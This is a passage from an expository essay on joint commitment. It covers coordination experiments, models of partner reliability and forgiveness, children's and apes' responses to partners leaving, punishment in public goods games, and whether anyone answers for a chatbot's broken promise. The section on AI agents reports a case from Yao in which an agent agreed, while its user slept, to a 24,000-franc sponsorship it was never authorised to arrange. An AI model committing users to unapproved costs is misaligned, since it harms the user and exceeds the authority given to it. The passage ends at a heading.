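Some of the other ways to reduce uncertainty about a partner are automatic. People in adjacent rocking chairs tend to rock in time with each other, even when the chairs have different natural tempos. People also exaggerate their movements to make them easier to interpret. Routines, conventions and shared scripts leave less uncertainty to begin with. Two experienced removal workers, for example, hardly need to discuss who walks backwards. These mechanisms mainly reduce instrumental and common ground uncertainty.

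Processes other than commitment also affect motivation. People readily identify with a group, even one that an experimenter has formed by tossing a coin, and then favour its members. Guilt and sympathy also motivate people without an agreement. If Ines knows that Karl feels guilty whenever he lets anyone down, she can predict that he will stay whether or not he said "Yes, let's".

Michael and Pacherie reply that commitments work largely by triggering and combining these processes. An announcement can create a new expectation, and the speaker will then anticipate guilt or other people's anger if she disappoints it. It can also draw attention to an existing expectation. Two housemates who agree to keep the house tidy may watch each other more closely, which also triggers the automatic processes. These processes affect commitments in turn, because people who already feel in step with each other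 are more willing to rely on each other's word.

Michael and Pacherie support the point about attention with an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes. Participants could divide $10 with a stranger or pay $1 to leave the game and keep the other $9. Many paid to leave, but few did when the stranger would never learn there was money to share. This suggests that people feel pressure from expectations they know about. It does not show that the person with the expectation can predict how they will respond, and Michael and Pacherie say they know of no data that directly test this.

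In their reply, the value of a commitment depends on how predictable the partner already is. They remark that nobody needs to commit to brushing their teeth before bed if they are sure to do it anyway. A commitment should improve prediction most when partners are strangers, the task is new, or nothing else in the situation would prompt guilt or team spirit.

### What observers expect, and what partners do

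People can take the way others work together as a sign of commitment. In *Observing Joint Action*, Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) showed adults in the United States videos of two neighbours, Peter and Thomas. Peter has to clear a pile of sand that blocks Thomas's way home, and Thomas stops to help. In one version, one man fills a bucket and passes it to the other to empty. In the other version, each man fills and empties his own bucket. Both versions have the same number of steps and buckets.

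In the first experiment, 219 people watched both versions. On average, they estimated that Thomas would help for 31.8 minutes when the men formed a chain and 29.0 minutes when they worked separately (p = 0.01). Only 13% and 12%, respectively, thought he had an obligation to help, so the difference does not seem to come from a belief that he owed Peter more.

Another experiment resembled Karl's situation. The video ended with the helper's phone ringing, and 209 people rated how likely he was to take the call, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 4 (highly likely). The average was 3.1 for the chain and 3.4 for separate work, so observers thought the helper was less likely to answer in the chain but would probably still do so. They also judged answering to be less appropriate in the chain, perhaps because they sensed a weak demand on him that they would not have called an obligation.

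Michael and colleagues suggest that tight coordination puts pressure on each partner because the other is visibly relying on him. If Thomas walks off, Peter is left holding a full bucket and has to reorganise the work. But these experiments measured how long participants expected Thomas, a character in a video, to keep working, and nobody observed how long a real helper would have stayed. The neighbours made no agreement in either version, so the results also don't show how much an agreement would have changed the estimates. Michael reports that a similar study, with a robot clearing toys from a desk, found no significant difference between the chain and separate work.

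Coordination affects how long people work for a partner. McEllin, Felber and Michael (2022), in *The fruits of our labour*, had 56 people drum in time with two supposed partners, both played by the same assistant. Only one partner adapted to the participant's rhythm. Participants then pressed a key to earn points for each partner in turn, for as long as they were willing.

The drummers pressed about 246 times on average for the adaptive partner and 210 times for the other. The gap was about 53 presses when they believed the unadaptive partner could hear them, which made that partner seem unwilling to adapt, but only about 18 when they believed the partner could not hear them. In a second experiment, where partners tried to match each other's choices of pattern, the corresponding gaps were about 66 and 8 presses, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. People seem to reciprocate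 a partner's willingness to adapt. The observers of the sand pile may therefore have been right about the direction of the effect, although the drummers were not offered a more attractive alternative.

A partner may become more reliable without anyone expecting it. In *Coordinated decision-making boosts altruistic motivation*, Chennells, Woźniak and colleagues (2022) had 52 people play a game with either the same partner in every round or a new one each time. The partners were simulated, but participants believed they were real. In each round, a participant could match the partner's choice, which paid both of them, or take an alternative that paid only the participant and was often worth more. The odds of matching were about 1.5 times as high with a constant partner as with a changing one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.37).

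In a second experiment, 97 other people decided whether to bet that the partner had turned down such an alternative. Their odds of trusting a constant partner were about 0.7 times their odds of trusting a changing one (0.59 to 0.86). Chennells and colleagues suggest that participants may have been wary because the partner could affect their earnings but they could not affect the partner's. Participants also never learned what their partners had chosen. The researchers point out that even if they had, seeing a partner coordinate when it pays is not direct evidence that the partner resists temptation.

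### Evidence with and without temptation

Finishing a job is stronger evidence of commitment when the partner was tempted to quit. Suppose Ines thinks Karl is equally likely to be a committed partner or an opportunist who helps only while it suits him. Both types always finish the job when nothing better comes up. When something does, a committed partner finishes with probability 0.9 and an opportunist with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, if Karl finishes despite a better option, Ines should raise her probability that he is committed from 0.5 to 0.75. If he finishes when nothing better came up, it should stay at 0.5.

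Ines multiplies her initial probability for each type by the probability that such a partner would do what she has seen, then divides by the total. After 20 jobs without temptation, the probability that Karl is committed is

(0.5 × 1²⁰) / (0.5 × 1²⁰ + 0.5 × 1²⁰) = 0.5.

She has learned nothing about which type he is. If she then sees him finish one job after turning down a better offer, the probability becomes

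(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

| What Ines has seen | Probability that Karl is committed | Probability that he finishes the next time he is tempted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 successes without temptation | 50% | 60% |
| These and 1 success under temptation | 75% | 75% |
| These and 2 successes under temptation | 90% | 84% |
| 20 successes without temptation, then 1 failure under temptation | 12.5% | 37.5% |

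A record of jobs done without temptation is more informative if the two types differ slightly even on ordinary days. If committed partners finished 99% of these jobs and opportunists 95%, 20 successes would raise the probability of commitment to about 70%, which is still lower than after a single success under temptation. To learn from a success under temptation, Ines also has to know that Karl was tempted. If he ignores a message about a concert and doesn't tell her, she will count it as an ordinary evening.

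Karl's "Yes, let's" is no evidence of his type if opportunists say it just as readily, but agreeing could still change what he does. If having agreed raised an opportunist's chance of staying from 0.3 to 0.5, Ines's forecast that Karl will stay at the next temptation would rise from 60% to 70%, even though she would have learned nothing about his type.

He, Offerman and van de Ven tried to separate two ways communication can increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 74% of the increase (about 41 points) to players recognising how cooperative their partners were and acting on it, and the remaining 26% (about 15 points) to the commitment created by promises.

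A partner can provide better evidence by doing something that would leave an opportunist worse off overall. *Cooperating to show that you care* derives the condition for such a signal to be honest. Suppose Karl can do Ines a favour before they play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If he does, she trusts him and cooperates, and if he doesn't, they get 1 each. An opportunist who cares nothing for her gains 4 points by winning her trust and betraying it. A partner who values each of her points at 0.8 of his own gains 2 points for himself by cooperating. If the favour is worth 3 points to her, she gains 5 in all, which he values at 4, so his total gain is 6. If Karl must give up 5 points to do the favour, it is therefore worth doing if he is the partner who cares about her and will cooperate, but not if he is the opportunist.

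In this model, the benefit to Ines matters because a trustworthy partner cares about it. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* instead models a contribution as informative because of what the contributor gives up, even if it benefits nobody.

Another clue is whether a partner checks how much they would give up by helping. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, helpers who did not check the cost to themselves later returned 48.7% of the money others entrusted to them, compared with 43.5% for those who did, a real but small difference. Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser (2022), in *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, report that people correctly expect more from partners who don't check, but also that people check more often when they can do so secretly. A partner who seems not to have checked may therefore have done so in secret.

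### When a merely cooperative partner is easier to predict

An uncommitted partner can be easier to predict than a committed one if Ines knows what drives his behaviour. Suppose an uncommitted partner leaves for every better offer, while a committed partner turns down 60% of them. Both always finish when there is no offer. The table shows how often Ines would be wrong if she made the best possible guess each day about whether her partner would finish.

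| Partner | Days with a better offer | Wrong guesses if Ines knows about the offers | Wrong guesses if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves for every offer | 1 in 10 | 0% | 10% |
| Leaves for every offer | 1 in 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Resists 60% of offers | 1 in 10 | 4% | 4% |
| Resists 60% of offers | 1 in 2 | 20% | 20% |

If Ines can see every offer, she can predict the first partner perfectly, although he is less reliable. If she can't, the committed partner is easier to predict, and his advantage grows as offers become more common. Her best guess is always that the committed partner will finish, so knowing about his offers would not improve it. In this practical sense, as Michael puts it, commitments make behaviour predictable when desires and interests fluctuate. A commitment that held against only 40% of offers would not have this effect.

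Aligned interests make a partner easy to predict for the same reason that full information does. If a neighbour cannot get his own sofa upstairs until Ines's table is out of the way, she can expect his help without a promise. Habits also make a partner predictable while the surroundings stay the same. Rossetti and colleagues conclude that people predict cooperation fairly accurately from past behaviour and features of the situation, but often misjudge what personal traits indicate. For example, people consistently expect women to be more cooperative than men, although gender does not consistently predict cooperation.

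A habit can also start to resemble a commitment. Michael describes two colleagues, Polly and Pam, who smoke a cigarette together every afternoon without ever having agreed to. He and two other researchers asked people to imagine being stood up in such a case. People said they would be more annoyed after a few years of meetings than after a few days, as if their expectation had changed from a prediction into something closer to a demand.

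Predictions from habit and interest fail when the conditions behind them change. The neighbour may sell his sofa, or Karl may start working on Thursday evenings, when he has always helped. Ines would then have to work out again what each of them wants. A credible agreement could let her predict what they will do despite the change, and it could cover something the two had never done before, such as moving a piano on a Sunday morning. But if Karl's new job pays far more than anything he has turned down before, even a good record of keeping agreements may be a poor guide to whether he will come.

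## What does commitment add when a partner lapses or wants to leave?

Even a reliable partner sometimes fails to do their part. If Karl stops partway and the table is left on the landing, Ines's best response depends on why he stopped.

- *Accident.* Karl's hand slips. He was trying to do his part, so Ines learns little about his motives, and they can pick the table up again.
- *Ignorance.* Karl lifts the table by a loose leaf because nobody told him it comes off. He will do it again unless Ines shows him where to hold.
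- *Excused failure.* Karl puts the table down to help a neighbour who has collapsed. This gives Ines no reason to think he would leave for a concert.
- *Requested release.* Karl asks to finish tomorrow and Ines agrees, so she can make other plans.
- *Breach.* Karl leaves for the concert without asking. Ines needs another helper tonight and should rely on him less when he has a better offer.

Ines would drive away good helpers if she treated every failure as a breach, but an opportunist could take advantage of her if she excused them all as accidents.

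### How children respond to failures

Children draw some of these distinctions by the age of three. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2017) had 144 three-year-olds agree in pairs to play a game, which then broke down for one of three reasons. When the partner deliberately defected, children protested, became upset and later told on her. They taught her when she didn't seem to know how to play, and blamed the apparatus when it broke.

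All these pairs had made a joint commitment, so the experiment cannot show what difference the commitment made. In Kanngiesser and colleagues' 2017 research on promises, three- and five-year-olds protested when a partner broke a promise, but not when the partner had promised nothing.

Commitment may also make children more willing to make up for a partner's failure. In Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello's *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (2013), children who had agreed to do a puzzle with a puppet were more likely to take over its role when necessary than children who worked on a separate puzzle. It was not clear that they were also less likely to tell on a puppet that cheated or more likely to share rewards equally. Here too, the children could have helped more because they shared a task, rather than because they had agreed to do it together.

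Young children seem to find excuses harder to judge. In *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues, 2023), 60 three-year-olds worked with a puppet to get stickers out of a box, without any spoken agreement. The puppet then left, either to play another game or to help someone. The children reacted similarly to both reasons, and some in each group actively released the puppet. Bonalumi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which three- and five-year-olds judged a broken promise less harshly when the partner had a good motive. But the motive made no difference to whether they told on the partner, liked them or would invite them to collaborate again.

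### Notice or permission?

Gilbert holds that Karl is at fault if he leaves without Ines's agreement, unless they have some special understanding. Bratman thinks it is strained to insist on this when two people happen to meet on Fifth Avenue and walk a few blocks together. Both appeal to what seems intuitively right, so the philosophers Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar asked other people what seemed right to them.

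*Normativity in joint action* (2019) reports a study in which American adults read short stories and answered questions on a scale from 0 to 6. In one story, Alexander helps Will push his broken-down car and then walks off without a word. The median rating of Alexander's obligation to tell Will he was leaving was 4 if he had pushed for a few seconds, 3.5 if he had offered to help and pushed for many minutes, and 0 if he had just walked past. Respondents did not think he had been obliged to help to begin with.

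Participants were less sure that the person left behind could complain. When two people walked down Fifth Avenue chatting and one left, the median rating of the other's right to "call out" the leaver was only 1, compared with 0 when the two had merely walked side by side.

In *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) asked 214 people whether the walker who left had to seek permission. The table shows the median ratings.

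| What the walkers did | How far they were acting together | Need for permission |
|---|---|---|
| Walked side by side by chance | 1 | 0 |
| Noticed each other and chatted | 2.5 | 0 |
| Chatted, laughed and kept pace | 4 | 1 |
| Promised to walk together to 55th Street, but one left at 59th | 4 | 3 |

In a second survey, of 192 people, the median rating for the chatting walkers was 5 for an obligation to give notice and 1 for a need to seek permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that acting together creates an obligation to give notice, while the obligation to seek permission comes from promising. Even a promise raised the median rating for permission only to the middle of the scale. The promise also gave the walkers a destination, which the other walkers did not have, so some of its effect may come from having agreed where to stop, and not from the word "promise".

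The philosopher Guido Löhr objects that respondents rated whether the walker "should" give notice but whether the walker "has to" seek permission. There are many things people should do without having to. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, therefore asked 101 new people whether the walker "should" seek permission. The median was 0.15 for the chatting walkers and 4 for those who had promised. Neither set of ratings differed significantly from the earlier one, although the difference for promises came close (p = 0.066). The new respondents came from a different recruitment site, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled, but the wording is unlikely to explain ratings near zero.

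Löhr also suggests that partners may have to ask permission even when the other is obliged to give it, as when a pupil asks to go to the toilet. Survey respondents, he suggests, may miss such a weak requirement. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reply that people can tell the difference between having to ask and being likely to get permission, since a pupil who walked out could hardly excuse himself by saying that he expected the teacher to agree.

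Löhr worries more broadly that someone who can end an obligation by announcing that he is leaving was hardly obligated at all. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar answer that people can be obligated to protect their partners from significant loss, and that a timely warning may be enough to protect them.

How much a warning protects Ines depends on when she gets it. In the earlier stag hunt, a warning from Karl before they set out would let her switch to the hare, so she would lose 1 point instead of 4. If they are carrying a table upstairs and he tells her halfway up that he is leaving, she still has a table she cannot move. The surveys asked about permission only in the case of a walk, where the other person loses very little if their partner leaves.

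### When children's partners leave

Children who have made an explicit agreement seem to care more about permission. In Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello's *Three- and 5-year-old children’s understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment* (2019), 144 children made an agreement with a puppet to collect beads from a machine, saying "okay" and giving a high five. The largest containers needed two players. In the middle of the game, the puppet either left without a word, said it had forgotten something and had to go, or gave the same reason and asked if that was okay.

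| Children's response | Left silently | Gave notice | Asked, and the child agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds who protested | 83% | 38% | 8% |
| Five-year-olds who protested | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Three-year-olds who wanted the puppet scolded | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Five-year-olds who wanted the puppet scolded | 75% | 58% | 17% |

Children protested less as the puppet left if it had given notice, but afterwards they judged it about as harshly as one that had left silently, and waited about as long for it to come back. They were more forgiving if it had asked permission to leave. The results may make asking look somewhat more effective than it was, because the researchers excluded six children who refused permission.

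Being asked did not noticeably affect which puppet the children wanted to play with next time. Here, as in Li's study, what reduced blame did not clearly make a partner more attractive for future work.

Young children may also be reacting to disappointment without fully understanding agreements. Chennells and Michael (2022), in *Breaking the right way*, cite a 1988 study by Mant and Perner. Children in the study heard about a boy who failed to meet a girl at the swimming pool. Only the oldest group, aged nine and a half on average, thought he was naughtier if the two had agreed to meet than if they had not.

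### Can one partner end a commitment alone?

The surveys count against Gilbert's claim as a description of what people usually expect. She could reply that the chatting walkers, like Patty and Fred, had an understanding that either could leave after saying so. This is plausible for a chance meeting, but if she explained every similar result this way, it would be hard to find a case that could count against her claim.

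Gilbert also treats promises as a kind of joint commitment, so she needs to explain why people expect someone who has made a promise to ask permission, but not someone who is just walking with a friend. Perhaps agreeing on a destination rules out the understanding that either person may leave early. The surveys did not test simple agreements such as "Shall we?" and "Yes, let's". Testing these would give the most useful evidence about Ines and Karl.

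Michael and Butterfill, in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested Gilbert's related claim that a shared intention survives when the people who have it change their minds. In their story, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way, Olive tells a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." In one version, each has secretly decided to go only halfway. In another, the two are hiking separately and Olive has decided to stop halfway.

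The 92 participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that Olive's statement was accurate. The average was 4.56 when neither hiker had changed their mind, 2.43 when both secretly had, and 2.86 when they were hiking separately. Ratings of the hikers' commitment to reach the top followed a similar pattern (4.08, 2.43 and 2.89). Gilbert's theory predicts that a secret change of mind makes no difference to either rating.

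The results for a story about tennis were more mixed. Participants were nearly as willing to accept "We are playing a 5-set match" when both players had secretly decided to stop after two sets (3.47 compared with 3.88, not a significant difference). But they rated the players as less committed (2.83 compared with 3.70).

In both stories, both people had changed their minds, so the experiments do not show whether one person can end a shared intention alone. Michael and Butterfill also doubt that surveys can decide between the theories. They note that Gomez-Lavin and Rachar found the obligation to give notice to be as strong in minimal encounters as in fuller cooperation, and that Bratman can accept that obligations often accompany acting together. If only Ned had changed his mind, Olive would still need to know, whether or not their shared intention had survived.

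### Deciding whether to ask

Someone who wants to leave also has to decide whether to raise the matter with their partner. Chennells and Michael describe James, who has agreed to go for a walk with Giulia on Saturday morning. In one version of the example, he wakes up wanting to stay at home with someone he met the night before; in another, he discovers a leaking pipe. On what they call the "simple view", he only has to ask Giulia to release him, and he is free if she agrees.

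They object that this does not explain why James might feel awkward about asking, why Giulia might find it hard to refuse, or why their friendship might suffer even if she says yes. His request may also lead her to conclude that he was never very keen on walking and to stop inviting him.

In their own account, James imagines negotiating with Giulia. He considers how strongly she expects him to come and what she has given up by relying on him, such as brunch with her sister. He also imagines how she would react and how he would feel, and these feelings help him compare things as different as a morning in bed and a disappointed friend. If he can't warn her because his phone is broken, he has more reason to go, because she will keep waiting.

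Chennells and Michael propose this as a psychological explanation but do not test it directly. It helps explain why people sometimes keep commitments that their partners would have released them from. But an imagined negotiation uses only what the person imagining it knows. Karl may suppose that Ines would happily finish tomorrow, unaware that her father is arriving tonight and cannot get past the table. If Karl asks her, she can tell him about her father.

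### Interrupted bonobos

Going back to an interrupted activity is a simple form of repair, and some other animals do it as well as humans. In *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, Heesen and colleagues (2020) interrupted bonobos that were grooming each other. In some trials a keeper called one animal's name, and in others the researchers made it seem that the whole group was about to be fed.

According to Science News' *Bonobos, much like humans, show commitment to completing a joint task*, the bonobos generally returned to the same partner within a minute and often continued grooming the same part of the body. They resumed grooming themselves or playing alone only about half the time. Bonobos that had started a grooming session or interrupted it for food gestured and called more when they restarted it. The researchers suggest that the bonobos may have been somewhat aware of breaking a joint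 commitment.

*The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* offers a simpler explanation of similar behaviour, which is that bonobos enjoy grooming and want to go back to it. On this view, a partner making a sacrifice to keep the activity going would be better evidence of commitment. The comparison with solitary activities does not rule out this explanation, since bonobos may just enjoy grooming with a partner more than what they do alone.

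Apes also do things that resemble giving notice and protesting. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* reports that bonobos and chimpanzees exchanged looks or signals before leaving a grooming or play session. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025), a human stopped partway through a tug-of-war, and more than 60% of adult apes signalled to the human on the first trial, though infant bonobos rarely did. Apes may use these signals to restart an activity they enjoy, whether or not they feel bound to continue it.

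### Forgiveness without commitment

People who have made no commitment can also recover from a lapse if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose Ada and Ben, the farmers, again choose at the same time each season whether to help. If each stops helping forever after the other's first failure, one accidental failure ends their cooperation. A milder strategy is *tit-for-tat*, helping in the first season and then copying what the other did the season before.

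Tit-for-tat also handles accidents badly. If Ada oversleeps once and misses Ben's harvest, he refuses to help her next season while she helps him. She then copies his refusal while he copies her help. They keep taking turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 points instead of 3, until another mistake breaks the pattern.

Partners can escape a cycle of retaliation by sometimes forgiving. If each always helps after the other has helped, and helps with probability one third after the other has defected, a single accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives and cooperation resumes.

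Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. Let T, R, P and S be the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs. In a long game where later seasons count as much as the present one, forgiveness is safe if

q ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The two terms cover two ways of exploiting a forgiving partner:

- *Defecting once.* Ada gains 2 points by defecting (5 instead of 3). If she then goes back to helping, Ben retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs her 3 points. The defection does not pay if 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most one third.
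- *Always defecting.* Ben helps with probability q each season, so Ada averages 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This is no better than 3 if q is at most one half.

The lower limit applies, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 they can safely forgive up to a third of defections. If there is only a 90% chance of another season, the limit falls to about 26%. With a 60% chance, even tit-for-tat without forgiveness fails, because a defection gains 2 points now and loses an expected 1.8 later. The threat never to help again would still deter defection, but a single accidental defection would end cooperation permanently.

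Random forgiveness treats accidents and deliberate defections alike. At the one-third limit, Ben punishes two thirds of Ada's accidents and forgives a third of her deliberate defections. If she can explain herself, he could forgive every genuine accident. She could also lie, but by the same calculation, she gains nothing by defecting and making up an excuse as long as he believes no more than a third of false excuses and retaliates whenever he doesn't believe her.

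Neighbours can explain themselves without having made a commitment, but on Gilbert's account a joint commitment also entitles Ben to demand an explanation, which may itself discourage Ada from defecting. Forgiveness, by contrast, comes only after Ben has lost his harvest, when it is too late to hire someone else. If Ada missed the harvest because she had written down the wrong date, she may do the same next year unless he tells her.

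## Does being answerable to partners prevent defection?

If Ada doesn't help with Ben's harvest, he can refuse to help with hers next season, whether or not she promised him anything. If they had a joint commitment, he could also call her to account, and she would have to accept his right to do so. Being answerable prevents defection only if that right changes what Ada or Ben does.

### Standing and retaliation

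Gilbert argues that partners have the standing to rebuke each other because they created the commitment together. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who ran many of the experiments with children described earlier, goes further in a passage from his 2016 book that Gilbert quotes, saying that partners in a joint commitment agree to "sanction together whichever of us" fails to conform. Ada would then have helped to authorise Ben's rebuke, which gives her a reason to accept it. Gilbert suggests a more cautious version, in which partners understand that they should use their standing to rebuke as far as this helps to bring about future conformity.

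Anyone with the means can retaliate for any reason, with or without standing, and the target may hit back. Suppose Ben has to give up 1 point to take 3 from Ada. If she accepts the penalty, he loses only that point. If she thinks he had no right to impose it and takes 3 points from him in return half the time, he loses 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 points on average. Accepted standing could therefore make partners more willing to enforce a commitment, even if the penalties stayed the same. Ada may also feel ashamed, rather than merely angry, when the person rebuking her has standing.

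### When anyone can punish

Economists study punishment with the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), each of four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor lost 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended up with 32 tokens, but a free rider who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything ended up with 44.

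In one condition, players could see each other's contributions and then pay 1 token to take 3 from anyone they chose. Four such deductions would cancel the free rider's gain of 12 tokens. The 1,120 students in 16 cities played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. They stayed in the same groups but did not know who the other members were or who had punished them. The table shows average contributions in six of the cities.

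| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. The main reason seems to be that some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. In some cities, they did so as harshly as they punished free riders. Contributions were lower in cities with more of this "antisocial" punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

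Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely explanation for antisocial punishment. Players who had been punished in one round spent more on it in the next, perhaps because they guessed that the high contributors had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. We would expect this if punishment works best where people agree on what deserves it, though other differences between the countries could also explain it.

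Even successful punishment can be wasteful, because it costs both parties money. *Legitimate Punishment, Feedback, and the Enforcement of Cooperation* (Faillo, Grieco and Zarri) reports that average earnings were lower with punishment than without it in 13 of the 16 cities. Other research suggests that the gains can outweigh the costs over a much longer game. The paper also cites experiments in which players could punish their punishers, which led to feuds and eventually to a collapse in cooperation.

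None of these players had agreed to contribute, so on Gilbert's account they had no obvious standing to rebuke each other. The experiments therefore show the effect of being able to punish without a clear right to do so.

### When only some people may punish

Faillo and colleagues tested a form of legitimate punishment by having 168 students in Trento, Italy, play a similar game for 20 rounds. In one version, anyone could punish anyone. In another, players could punish only those who had contributed less than they had, so punishers had earned the right to punish and their targets had done something to deserve it.

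Players contributed more under the restricted rule (z = 2.61, p ≈ 0.009; the published p-value of 0.08 appears to be a misprint). They also earned more, although the number of punishment points did not differ significantly. Under the restricted rule, low contributors gave more after being punished. When anyone could punish, low contributors showed no clear response, and high contributors gave less after being punished.

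This doesn't show that accepted standing made the difference. When anyone could punish, 19.5% of punishment points went to people who had contributed more than the punisher. The restricted rule prevented this and gave players a new reason to contribute, since the highest contributor couldn't be punished. It would have had both effects even if everyone had thought it unfair.

A third version gives some support to the idea that players cared about entitlement. The same restrictions applied, but players could not see contributions larger than their own. Contributions were then no higher than when anyone could punish. Perhaps people accept punishment more readily when they can see what entitles the punisher to impose it, or they may just need to see what a good contribution looks like. With only 14 groups in each version, the experiment is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

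*Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman, 2011) describes an experiment with Ugandan farmers that comes closer to isolating the effect of accepted authority. Groups of about ten played six rounds, each with an endowment worth about half a day's wages. After two rounds, some groups chose one member as a monitor by lottery and others elected one by secret ballot. Only the monitor could punish, at the same price as in the 16-city experiment, and the monitor gained nothing from what the others contributed.

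Grossman and Baldassarri report that 1,541 farmers from 50 communities took part, and that those who elected their monitor contributed more than those whose monitor was chosen by lottery. Both kinds of monitor had the same powers, so the difference must come from the election. The farmers may have felt more bound to accept the decisions of someone they had helped choose, or they may have elected people who were better at the job. Grossman tried to make the second explanation less likely by recruiting farmers from six different villages who held no leadership position. Monitors also served for the rest of the game, which ruled out the explanation that elected monitors punished more strictly to be re-elected.

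The punisher's motives also seem to matter. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* reports that punishment by stronger players was more likely to provoke retaliation and defection, and suggests that the punished players saw it as competition. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 950 people played a game in which one player could share $20 with another and a third could fine the first. Paying the third player to impose fines undermined cooperation. This may be because someone who profits from fines might impose them whether or not you share, so sharing no longer protects you.

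The review *Punishment* cites nine studies in support of the view that punishment promotes cooperation better when people decide on it by consensus. But *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) found no such benefit when players sometimes got false information about who had cooperated. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, giving one member all the power to punish ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation either.

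Standing is therefore of limited use to partners who do not know what happened. Ben may be entitled to rebuke Ada for missing his harvest, but if she was in hospital, the rebuke will not make her more reliable. Demanding an explanation first could prevent that mistake, but players in these games could only impose penalties.

The experiments suggest that punishment prevents more defection when people accept the punisher's authority, although few of them separate the effect of acceptance from that of better-aimed penalties. None of them compares partners who have made a joint commitment with partners who have not. *Strike one hundred to educate one* mentions research in which prior commitments curbed the punishment of cooperators, as Gilbert and Tomasello would predict.

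### Who answers for a chatbot's promise?

If Karl breaks a promise to Ines, she knows whom to rebuke. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that when a chatbot breaks one, there may be nobody suitable. His argument runs as follows:

1. Promises and statements create obligations to particular people. Someone who promises to mow your lawn owes it to you, not to the public.
2. People can only make sense of what chatbots produce by treating it as promises, statements and the like.
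3. So when a chatbot "promises" something, the user expects someone to answer for it.
4. The chatbot does not seem capable of answering.
5. Its developer cannot predict or control what a system that is still learning will say to a particular user.
6. So nobody can appropriately answer to the user.

Other philosophers reject the last step because they think a chatbot speaks for the people or company behind it, much as a lawyer speaks for a client. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose a future Alexa agrees to turn on your oven at six and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the system is still learning your habits. Löhr thinks you then have no one to hold to the promise. You can't answer for it as Alexa's owner, because the promise was made to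 you.

Step 5 is the weakest. People often answer for things they cannot control in detail, as when a restaurant apologises for a new waiter's mistake. Amazon could also promise to compensate users for spoiled dinners, and a law could require it to. Löhr accepts that a new law can fill a responsibility gap, but adds that this would confirm that the gap had existed. He prefers to broaden the idea of responsibility to include some chatbots, but it is not obvious how this would make them more reliable. A rebuke might affect Karl because he dislikes letting people down or wants to keep his friends, but Löhr quotes an objection by Butlin and Viebahn that losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests.

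Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose building agents that can take part in accountability themselves. They draw on a standard three-phase description in which one agent reports what it did, a second questions it and hears its justification, and the second then decides what should follow. The outcome may be a sanction, compensation, a corrected result or a new plan that prevents the same failure. An agent that expected such questions would have reason to give more resources to the tasks it must answer for, and to keep the information it would need to answer them. The agent would not need to feel shame, but its design would have to make the outcome affect its later choices. The paper is a research agenda and does not test whether such agents defect less.

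*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) approaches the question through tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Yao argues that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They adjust to feedback, divide a goal into steps and keep working on it, as a partner in Bratman's sense would, so users trust them and check their work less. But Yao denies that current systems have the commitments or common knowledge that real shared activity requires. Responsibility must then fall on the people involved, and Yao asks how to divide it between user and developer.

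In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay that, but eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access, but it had never asked him about sponsorship. Yao would have courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its task, and expect developers to build agents that check limits, confirm important steps and keep such records.

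### When everyone is responsible

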